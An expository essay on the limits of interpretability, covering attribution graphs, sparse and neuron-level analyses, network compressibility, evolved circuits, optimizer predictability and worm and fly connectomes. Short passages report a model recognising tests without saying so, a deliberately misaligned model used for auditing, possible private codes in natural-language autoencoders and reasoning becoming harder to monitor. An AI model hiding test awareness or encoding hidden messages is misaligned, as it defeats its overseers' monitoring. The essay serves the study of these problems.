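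| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. If only a violin is present, the check for "violin" gives 1 and the other two give 0. If a dog and a violin are both present, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for "dog" and "violin" each give only 0.5. So the scheme works well for concepts that rarely occur together. But neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so someone who studied only that neuron would struggle to say what it was for.

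A network with thousands of neurons can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. It contains all the information needed to find those concepts, but individual neurons, the easiest units to inspect, may be the wrong units to describe.

### Anthropic's replacement model

Anthropic's researchers tried to get around this problem by building a second, more readable model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its *attention* layers move information between tokens, and other layers process the information at each token. The researchers replaced the neurons in those other layers with features, which they trained to minimise

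(error in copying the original layers) + λ × (use of features).

The second part increases quickly as a feature becomes active and then levels off. It is therefore smaller when a few features are strongly active than when many are weakly active. A larger λ gives a description with fewer active features but more errors.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their replacement model had 30 million features, so a description of the whole model would still be long. But only about a hundred features are active at each token, so a description of what happens on a particular prompt can be much shorter.

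The replacement only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measured its accuracy on a smaller, 18-layer model, where the best version picked the same next token as the original in half of the tests. These tests left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or very easily. To make the two models' outputs match exactly, the researchers add corrections called *error nodes* for each prompt they study, but nobody can interpret these corrections. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, so their description shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

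The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output. The strength of each connection is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight between the two. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

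### From Dallas to Austin

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The attribution graph suggested that the model reached this answer in two ways at once. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other was a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which the model might have memorised.

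Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So they could explain the output and correctly predict how changing part of the computation would affect it.

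The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the chance that the second line would end in "green", but only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

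These results partly answer questions like the one Byrnes had asked about "apple" and "banana" less than two years earlier. They were also among the best cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A graph can also misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied the same kind of replacement on small networks whose workings the researchers knew. The replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of direct links and still match the network's behaviour. The penalty on using features encouraged such shortcuts, because they can need fewer features. In real language models, two ways of building the replacement sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour.

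This error leaves out real steps rather than adding false ones, so it casts little doubt on the step through Texas, which the experiments on the original model also support. The error is more worrying when a graph shows only a direct link, because someone might conclude that the model had memorised an answer it had actually reasoned out.

### Networks with few connections

In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, aiming to make the models easier to understand from the start. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to just a few others. The researchers then removed as much of a model as they could while keeping its ability to do a particular task.

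One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons near the start of the network. One responds to quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A person can follow the whole procedure, and the circuit does the task without the rest of the network.

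Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that were equally good at predicting text. Some of the complexity of ordinary networks therefore comes from how developers train them rather than from the tasks they do. But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could only partly explain some harder behaviours, such as keeping track of what a variable in a program refers to. They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

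### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who helped find one of the standard examples of superposition, argues that the field has misread the evidence. The paper claims that most neurons in ordinary networks already have a job that people can understand, so researchers can study the networks directly instead of building replacements.

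Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first studied the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A smaller version had broader categories rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, it had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

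In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative "poles" separately. About 90% of these poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

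A neuron's training history may connect jobs that seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". As training continued, it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined two things at random.

Cammarata points out that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much attention the researcher gives to weak responses. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that the head of OpenAI had taken a particular interest in the work while the two companies discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

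Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) further support the claim in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that neurons respond to relatively few inputs, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that one can predict when they will be active. Single neurons can have exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second use connected with tornadoes.

If Cammarata is right, researchers have a much better set of parts to start from. But Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, and even 2% of their poles is more than 60,000. Knowing what each one does also isn't enough to explain how they work together, just as knowing what a transistor does isn't enough to explain how the 6502 chip works.

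### How much of a model do people need to understand?

The two best-known industry teams in this field no longer make full explanations their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well, try to solve them directly and measure their progress with experiments.

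Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand models fully, but now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they have a greater need for tools that examine its internal activity.

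Partial explanations can answer urgent questions now. For example, an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a real system doesn't need to know how it writes poetry. Belrose went further in 2023 and was pessimistic about circuits research in general, because she thought methods that required fewer resources would be more useful.

The argument for full explanations is that a partial one may leave out what matters. Lindsey and colleagues said that their examples were "undoubtedly a biased sample", because their tools work better on some computations than others. If a dangerous behaviour depended on the error nodes or on why attention moved information, the tools might not detect it. ARC's stricter standard is meant to prevent such omissions.

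Soares raised a problem for both approaches. He expected researchers who understood AI systems better to learn how to make them more capable before learning how to make them safe. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) acknowledges that interpretability research can improve capabilities as well as safety, but its researchers expect their work to do more good than harm. The risk may be greater with full explanations, because someone who knew how every part worked would probably see which parts were inefficient.

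A partial explanation of a model can show that it is unsafe, because finding one dangerous circuit is enough. Showing that a model contains no dangerous circuit also requires some account of the rest of the model, or at least a good reason to think that the unexplained part is harmless. Nobody can provide either for a large model, so developers who release one rely on other evidence that it is safe.

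### Explanations that only an AI can follow

AI systems now do some of the interpreting. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a way to label features automatically, which is slow to do by hand. This should help with complexity, since the labels are short and a person can compare them with examples of text that activate the feature.

Anthropic has also trained models to describe internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns a list of internal values into a written description, and the second tries to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered values are close to the real ones.

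The descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases they indicated that Claude had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents that lacked them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

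But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which a description looked like ordinary English but its wording carried information that only the second copy could use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sounded plausible and became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

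Suppose an AI system produced a complete and correct explanation of a large model, but no person could follow it. The complexity would have moved from the model to the explanation, and people still wouldn't understand why the model behaved as it did. They would be in much the same position as mathematicians with the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Such an explanation could still be useful, because people could ask the AI about one behaviour at a time and test some of its answers. If it said a certain feature stood for Texas, they could replace that feature and see whether the model named a different capital. Checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. But people can check only the answers to questions they have thought of. Researchers also have no program that could confirm a complete explanation of a large neural network the way proof-checkers confirmed the Riemann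 proof.

### What the weights leave out

The weights don't contain a full record of training. Many different collections of text could produce nearly the same weights, so even someone with unlimited reasoning ability couldn't recover the exact training data from them. This is missing information, and it matters for some "why" questions. For example, the Texas features explain how Claude reached "Austin", but not which documents taught it that Austin is the capital.

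A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the training data might explain a model's output more satisfyingly than circuits do. If many documents would push a model towards "apple", and there is a sensible reason why they do, people might feel they understood the answer. Anthropic has studied this with *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, noted that when models answered questions about AI seeking power, some influential documents were science-fiction stories and discussions of AI safety, but that this didn't show they were the main cause of the answers. The method also requires the training data, which most developers don't release.

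The weights also don't determine what input a model will receive once people start using it, only how it responds to any given input. That input may include a user's question, hidden instructions from a company, a web page and the results of running a program. A model that books flights may choose a different flight because an airline changed a price a second earlier, and someone who had only the weights wouldn't know about the change.

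Chance can also affect what a language model writes. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate program usually picks one at random using those probabilities. If "apple" has a 60% chance and "banana" 40%, the model may have written "apple" only because of the random number that came up. If nobody recorded the inputs and the random numbers, studying the weights won't recover them.

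## Why are optimization processes and their products hard to understand?

An *optimization process* searches many possibilities and keeps those that score well. Examples include natural selection, the training of a neural network, and a chess program's choice of a move. The rule behind such a process is often simple, but its products are usually harder to understand because they are complex. Some products also depend on physical facts that nobody recorded.

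### Short code, long results

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that students can learn how this code works, but that training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and every step of the computation, yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

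Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a network's weights comes from the world, which is full of details that nobody could work out from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that deals with balloons has to store these facts, along with similar ones about thousands of other things. Lillicrap and Kording therefore doubt that any brief description could do the network's job.

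In their view, a useful description would let programmers write a powerful image-recognition or Go program directly instead of training one. That is a demanding standard, since a doctor can understand a heart without being able to build one. Interpretability researchers usually set a lower standard, but they can still explain only selected parts of large models.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, with limited success, because any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

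They attribute the difficulty partly to the number of possible games, which they put at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ for Go even if one counts only fairly likely ones. But that number doesn't show whether a game has a simple winning strategy. Suppose two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 3,000 counters in each heap, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible games, yet the second player can always win by copying each move in the other heap. Go is hard to summarise because it seems to have no such strategy.

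AlphaZero mastered Go and chess from the rules alone, so someone with unlimited reasoning ability could work out the best move in any position from the rules. But they couldn't work out from any training code that clowns hold balloons. For a person who has only the code, facts about balloons are missing information, while skill at Go is a computation they haven't done. The trained weights contain both the facts and the skill, so for a person who also has the weights, the obstacle in both cases is complexity.

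### How compressible are trained networks?

Researchers have since measured some of what Lillicrap and Kording had to guess. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model stores about them is memorized. GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight with a different set-up, so the figure isn't universal.

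At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly the text of a few thousand novels. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training data took up about seven terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed that much, so the model can't have memorised most of its data and must have learned general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until they ran out of capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less about each example and relied more on reusable patterns.

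Capacity is only an upper limit on the information a network holds, because networks contain a lot of redundancy. A tiny network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 0.5 behaves the same as one that multiplies by 4 and then by 0.25. Only the product of the two weights affects the output, so one number describes both. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied this redundancy in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until its prediction error had risen by a fixed amount. Models with less redundancy, according to a separate mathematical estimate, needed more allowed values to stay within that error. As training went on, redundancy fell and the models became harder to compress, which fits the idea that training fills the weights with information.

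Compressing a network doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, though. Rounding the weights, for example, doesn't reduce the number of weights or connections. Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers could shrink image-recognition networks to about 100,000 weights without making them any easier for people to understand.

Facts that nobody can derive appear to be harder to compress than reasoning skills. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models with 1,400 questions about such facts, including the year in which a museum opened. Specifying one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about nine bits. Among 100 downloadable models, newer ones did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the number of weights needed for a given level of reasoning skill halves every three and a half months.

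A system can contain a mass of facts and still be understandable. A telephone directory is nearly incompressible, but anyone can explain how it works and what would happen if a number changed. If a network stored its facts in a similar way, people might understand its methods without reading all the facts. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore stronger against a brief description of all the facts a network stores than against a brief description of how it uses them. But Li tested only the models' answers, which isn't enough to establish that a network stores facts separately from its methods.

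People can also settle for explaining only part of a network's behaviour. Rao proved that, for functions that change smoothly, the length of an explanation that is accurate everywhere may have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the explanation has to treat ten ranges of each input separately, it must cover 100 cases for two inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. An explanation of one small region only has to cover the few cases in that region, so it can be far shorter.

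### Order that nobody designed

Programmers understand large programs partly because they know the algorithms in them. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, for example, takes only a few lines to describe, even if the program that carries it out is long. Seiller (2026) proposes in *Mathematical Informatics* that a program has a *succinct algorithm* if a description of its steps is far shorter than the program. A complete list of a neural network's weights also describes its steps, but Seiller doesn't count that description as informative.

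Most programs have no succinct algorithm because there are far fewer short descriptions than programs. Most random strings can't be shortened much for the same reason. This argument requires a fixed way of turning each description into a program. Otherwise, the single step "do whatever this program does" would count as a succinct algorithm for any program.

The result concerns programs picked at random, which trained networks are not. Training rejects nearly all settings of the weights because they perform badly, and the few that perform well may be unusually orderly. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms.

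Living things offer some evidence, since they also evolved through selection without a designer. In *Book Review* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth recalls a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and asked an engineer to analyse it. The engineer refused because nobody had designed the circuit for people to understand. The biologist thought all of biology had this problem. Wentworth once agreed, but changed his mind largely because of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon.

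Alon examined how the bacterium *E. coli* switches its genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors, which can also regulate one another and themselves. In a map of 424 genes and 519 connections, 40 factors regulated themselves, whereas a random network of this size would have about one. A pattern called the *feed-forward loop* appeared 42 times, compared with about two in a random network.

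In a common kind of feed-forward loop, factor X switches on factor Y, and gene Z switches on only when both are present. Y takes time to build up, so if X appears only briefly, it is gone before there is enough Y, and Z stays off. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. A biologist who has learned this can treat each such loop as a single part, much as an engineer treats a group of transistors as an adder.

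Wentworth argues that only a few designs let cells work despite constant random disturbance. Some of these designs look pointless at first. When a cell builds a protein, for example, it attaches a molecule, spends energy on a side reaction and waits before going on. Wrong molecules attach more weakly, so the delay gives them time to fall off, which greatly reduces errors.

Alon's examples can't show how much of biology is understandable, because a textbook contains the mechanisms that biologists have managed to explain, and maps of gene networks may leave out tangled connections, which are harder to detect. The examples do refute the claim that evolved systems can't be understood, since explaining a system proves that it is understandable. A failed attempt to explain a system doesn't prove that it can't be understood, because someone may explain it later.

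### A circuit that depended on its own chip

The best-studied evolved circuit presents both obstacles. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a chip whose cells can be rewired by changing its memory. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells. A computer started with 50 random strings, tried each one on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. It scored each circuit on how differently its output responded to 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones.

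Many people thought this task was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while even the faster tone took 100,000 nanoseconds to repeat. No circuit in the first generation showed any ability to tell the tones apart. After about 4,100 generations, the best one gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

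Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and their connections formed many feedback loops. Some of the 32 had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suspected that these cells acted through the power supply or had an electromagnetic effect on neighbouring cells. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

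Thompson and Paul Layzell studied the circuit further in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. Each tone was a series of pulses, during which the input voltage was high. Within 20 nanoseconds of a pulse starting, the feedback loops settled into a fixed state, and the researchers could detect no further activity until the pulse ended. But within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the circuit responded correctly to how long it had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this. The researchers guessed that an electrical charge somewhere in the chip slowly built up or drained away during the pulse, but couldn't confirm it.

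Missing information was a bigger obstacle to understanding the circuit than complexity, although people noticed the strange wiring first. Thompson and Layzell largely overcame the difficulty of the tangled feedback loops. They could explain and simulate how most of the circuit turned a slight difference at the end of a pulse into a steady output, but they couldn't explain where the difference came from. Someone with unlimited reasoning ability and a perfect circuit diagram would have failed too, because the diagram left out the physical effect that measured the time.

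The partial explanation was still useful. An engineer might worry that such an odd circuit would suddenly fail after months of use, but every pulse returned the loops to the same fixed state, so small errors were very unlikely to build up.

Other evolved circuits have been harder to understand. In 2002 Layzell and Jon Bird described circuits they had evolved to produce a regular oscillation. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that did so legitimately often could not be understood when they were analyzed later.

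Human designers avoid these difficulties by dividing a circuit into parts and limiting how the parts can affect one another. Thompson instead proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that none could succeed by relying on the quirks of one chip. He wanted more reliable circuits, but they might also be easier to understand if Wentworth is right that few designs can cope with varied conditions.

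### Why these weights?

Some philosophers distinguish two ways a trained model can be opaque. A model is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why it produces its outputs. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights came from its training data. One way to find the cause of each is to take a model everyone understands, add a single property and see whether the model becomes opaque.

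Size can make a model inference-opaque without making it training-opaque. For example, a simple spam filter might set each word's weight by counting how often the word appears in spam and in genuine email. Even with a million words, anyone can explain a particular weight by pointing to the two counts. But the filter's classification of a long email may depend on more weights than anyone can keep in mind.

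The reverse can happen in a model with two weights. Suppose an alarm takes two readings, how far the temperature is above normal and how far the pressure is above normal. It multiplies each reading by its own weight and sounds if the sum is above zero. Both weights start at 0. Whenever the alarm stays silent in a dangerous case, the training program adds each of that case's readings to its weight. The training data contain two dangerous cases. In case P, the temperature is 2 above normal and the pressure is 1 above. In case Q, the temperature is 1 above normal and the pressure is 2 above.

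| Order of training | Final weights | Total when temperature is 1 above normal and pressure 1 below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 2 and 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | alarm sounds |
| Q, then P | 1 and 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | silence |

Whichever case comes first sets the weights, and the alarm then handles the second case correctly, so the weights don't change again. It is easy to see how either finished alarm works, but the reason one of them ignores a certain reading is that its training program happened to process case Q first.

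Large networks learn from small batches of examples, usually in random order. If nobody recorded the order, some of the information needed to explain the final weights is missing. If the developer kept the data, the order and the starting weights, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training. The remaining obstacle would then be complexity, since a million training steps on a billion weights involve 10¹⁵ adjustments.

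Entanglement, as well as size, seems to make a finished model hard to understand. Small models of most familiar kinds are easy to follow, but nobody has fully explained the Alignment Research Center's 432-weight network, in which the neurons constantly affect one another.

The two kinds of opacity also limit what we can explain with Lillicrap and Kording's short training code. Someone who understands the code knows how such networks learn and can train new ones for other tasks, which Lillicrap and Kording rightly consider valuable. But they won't know from the code why one network labelled a given photograph "cat". Similarly, a person can understand natural selection and not know why a particular beetle has spots.

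### Optimizers that choose actions

A chess program searches for good moves while it plays, so people face its choices one at a time. *Cognitive uncontainability* is an article on Arbital, a website where the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas. It argues that only someone who could play at least as well as Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could predict exactly where it would move. Anyone who could predict its moves could play that well by making those moves themselves.

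The argument is sound for someone who predicts every move in their head, but it allows a lot of partial prediction. When a player captures a queen and the opponent can safely recapture, even a beginner can often guess the next move. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and the same hardware could predict its moves by running it. An unaided person could have all the facts about the program and still be unable to do the calculation.

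Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to an observer, if it meets two conditions. First, the best strategies are too numerous and irregular for the observer to search through them all. Second, the observer can't rule out surprising events or ways of reaching a goal from what they know about how the domain works. The first condition is a form of complexity. The second usually involves missing information, although an observer who knows all the relevant laws might also fail to work out what those laws rule out.

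| Domain | Can the observer search the best strategies? | Do known rules exclude surprises? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on paper | yes | yes |
| Chess on paper | no | yes |
| Cooling a house, for an 11th-century reader | no | no |

Chess on paper meets only the first condition. A novice may not understand why a program gives up a rook, but the program can't break the rules by, for example, moving a bishop from a white square to a black one. A coach can explain the sacrifice by going through the possible replies, using only the rules and the position.

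An 11th-century person who wants to cool a house might think of running river water through it. Arbital argues that they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution. They don't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive a motor. Thinking harder about the drawing wouldn't supply these facts, so this is mainly a case of missing information. Arbital calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it can use facts the observer lacks to find strategies the observer wouldn't recognise as successful.

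The air conditioner may be easier to explain than the rook sacrifice, even though it sounds more mysterious. A few paragraphs on gases and motors would give the reader the main idea, and switching the machine on would prove that it works. The novice already knows every relevant fact about the sacrifice, but a full explanation might involve thousands of variations. So a strategy that uses only familiar rules can be harder to understand afterwards than one that nobody could have recognised in advance.

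Real situations usually allow more options than their rules suggest. A player who can't win at tic-tac-toe could still bribe the opponent, and Arbital points out that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. Thompson's circuit is a modest example, since it used a property of the chip that the chip's designers never intended anyone to use. But known laws still rule out many outcomes, and no chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

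Surprising strategies aren't proof of superior intelligence either. Arbital notes that a system may surprise people merely because it searches where they don't, even if it is less competent overall. The procedure that produced Thompson's circuit only copied, changed and scored strings of bits, and used no knowledge of electronics.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can often predict what an optimizer will achieve without knowing how. A passenger can expect to reach the airport without knowing the route, because the driver will take another road if one is closed. A strong chess player likewise adapts to the opponent's moves, so many different games end in the same result.

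Chess ratings put numbers on such predictions. The standard formula for a player's expected score in a game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points higher can expect 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 points per game. The ratings come from the results of earlier games, so the formula uses no information about how either player chooses moves. A person who has never learned chess can calculate the forecast.

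This kind of prediction requires a record of success. Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997, so before the second match nobody had good grounds to be certain it would win. Similarly, the people who doubted that evolution could produce Thompson's circuit had no earlier successes to go by. The prediction also requires that skill affect the outcome. In tic-tac-toe even a perfect player can only draw against a careful opponent, and skill doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin.

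The forecaster must also know the goal. In one version of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A spectator who mistook it for ordinary chess would expect the stronger player to capture as much as possible, and would mispredict most of the game. Developers know how they scored a network during training, but they can't infer from that alone what the network will pursue in situations that training didn't cover.

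Thompson's circuit shows how narrow such a forecast can be. Anyone who knew how the computer scored the circuits could have predicted that a successful one would tell the two tones apart under the test conditions, but couldn't have inferred from the score that it would do so under other conditions. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output for the higher tone was no longer steady.

Someone can reliably predict an optimizer's results and still be unable to answer most questions about it. A spectator who correctly expects a chess program to win can say that it would probably still win if its opponent opened differently, but not which of the opponent's moves was the mistake or whether the program would have won without its rook sacrifice. Answering those questions requires working through the moves, and in a difficult position even an expert may need a chess program to do it.

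## Is the mind hard to understand because facts are missing or because it is complex?

The brain is hard to understand for both reasons. Scientists have a nearly complete wiring map for a worm with 302 neurons, but the map is a poor guide to how signals travel because it leaves out other physical facts. Complexity would still be a problem if scientists had all those facts. Philosophers disagree more deeply about consciousness. Some think a complete physical description of the brain would leave facts out, while others think people can't imagine how much that description would contain. Still others think people lack a necessary ability or concept, which is neither missing information nor complexity.

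### A worm with a wiring map

A *connectome* is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. Biologists published a nearly complete one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. It shows the worm's *synapses*, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. But it often doesn't show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

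Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals between neurons directly. They engineered worms with neurons that they could switch on with light and that glowed more brightly when active. They held 113 of these worms still, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

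In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond than neurons several steps apart, so the wiring matters. But a large share of the directly connected pairs showed no effect.

They then simulated the worm's network to see what someone would expect from the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the simulation scored below 0, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

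Some of the missing facts were the strengths and signs of the connections. Fitting these values to the measurements, without adding connections, improved the agreement, but it was still poor. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to distant cells, and the connectome doesn't show these signals. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the measurements matched the connectome somewhat better.

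The neuron RID is a clear example. It has only a few weak connections, so the simulation predicted almost no response in three types of neuron that RID hardly reaches. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 other pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

Someone with unlimited reasoning ability and the worm's connectome would still get these responses wrong, so the obstacle is missing information. Some of the simulation's errors may come from its assumptions about timing, and the engineered worms were much less active than normal ones. But the result for RID doesn't depend on the simulation, because the connectome has no strong path from RID to the neurons that responded.

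### How many recordings would fill the gaps?

Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so it matters how few recorded neurons would be enough to predict the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. A "teacher" network stood in for a real brain. They gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

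A small number of recordings was enough to predict the remaining neurons well above chance when the wiring was known, but the predictions failed without it. The minimum number of recordings depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is how many numbers someone needs to describe what all the neurons are doing together.

Suppose a building has 1,000 identical lamps on three dimmer switches. Someone with the wiring plan can measure one lamp on each switch and work out how bright the rest are. Three measurements would also be enough for 10,000 lamps. Without the plan, they couldn't tell from the same measurements how bright the other lamps were.

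Two of the teacher networks used wiring from real fruit fly circuits, one that controls a larva's movements and one that tracks which way an adult is facing. But the teachers were simulations, and their neurons affected one another only through the wiring. RID also signals through drifting chemicals, so studying a real brain might require more measurements, or measurements of a different kind.

### Simulated flies

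Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms, but researchers have built surprisingly accurate models from fly connectomes. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of 45,669 neurons, of 64 types, in the part of the brain that detects motion. Nobody had measured how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse.

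The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome there would have been more than a million. They set these 734 by training the model to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from real neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more strongly to brightening or darkening, and identified the neurons that detect the direction of motion.

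Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted the preferences for light and dark but did badly on the direction of motion. With only a coarse map of which types of neuron connect, it predicted the activity poorly even after training.

The 50 versions also showed that the wiring and the task don't fully determine how each neuron responds. In real flies, a type of neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. Some versions reproduced this, but in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward versions were only about 0.4% better at the task than the downward ones, so task performance barely distinguished them. Two types of neuron send signals to T4c, and which of them preferred brightening also differed between the upward and downward versions. Recording T4c in a real fly could therefore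 settle the preferences of all three types.

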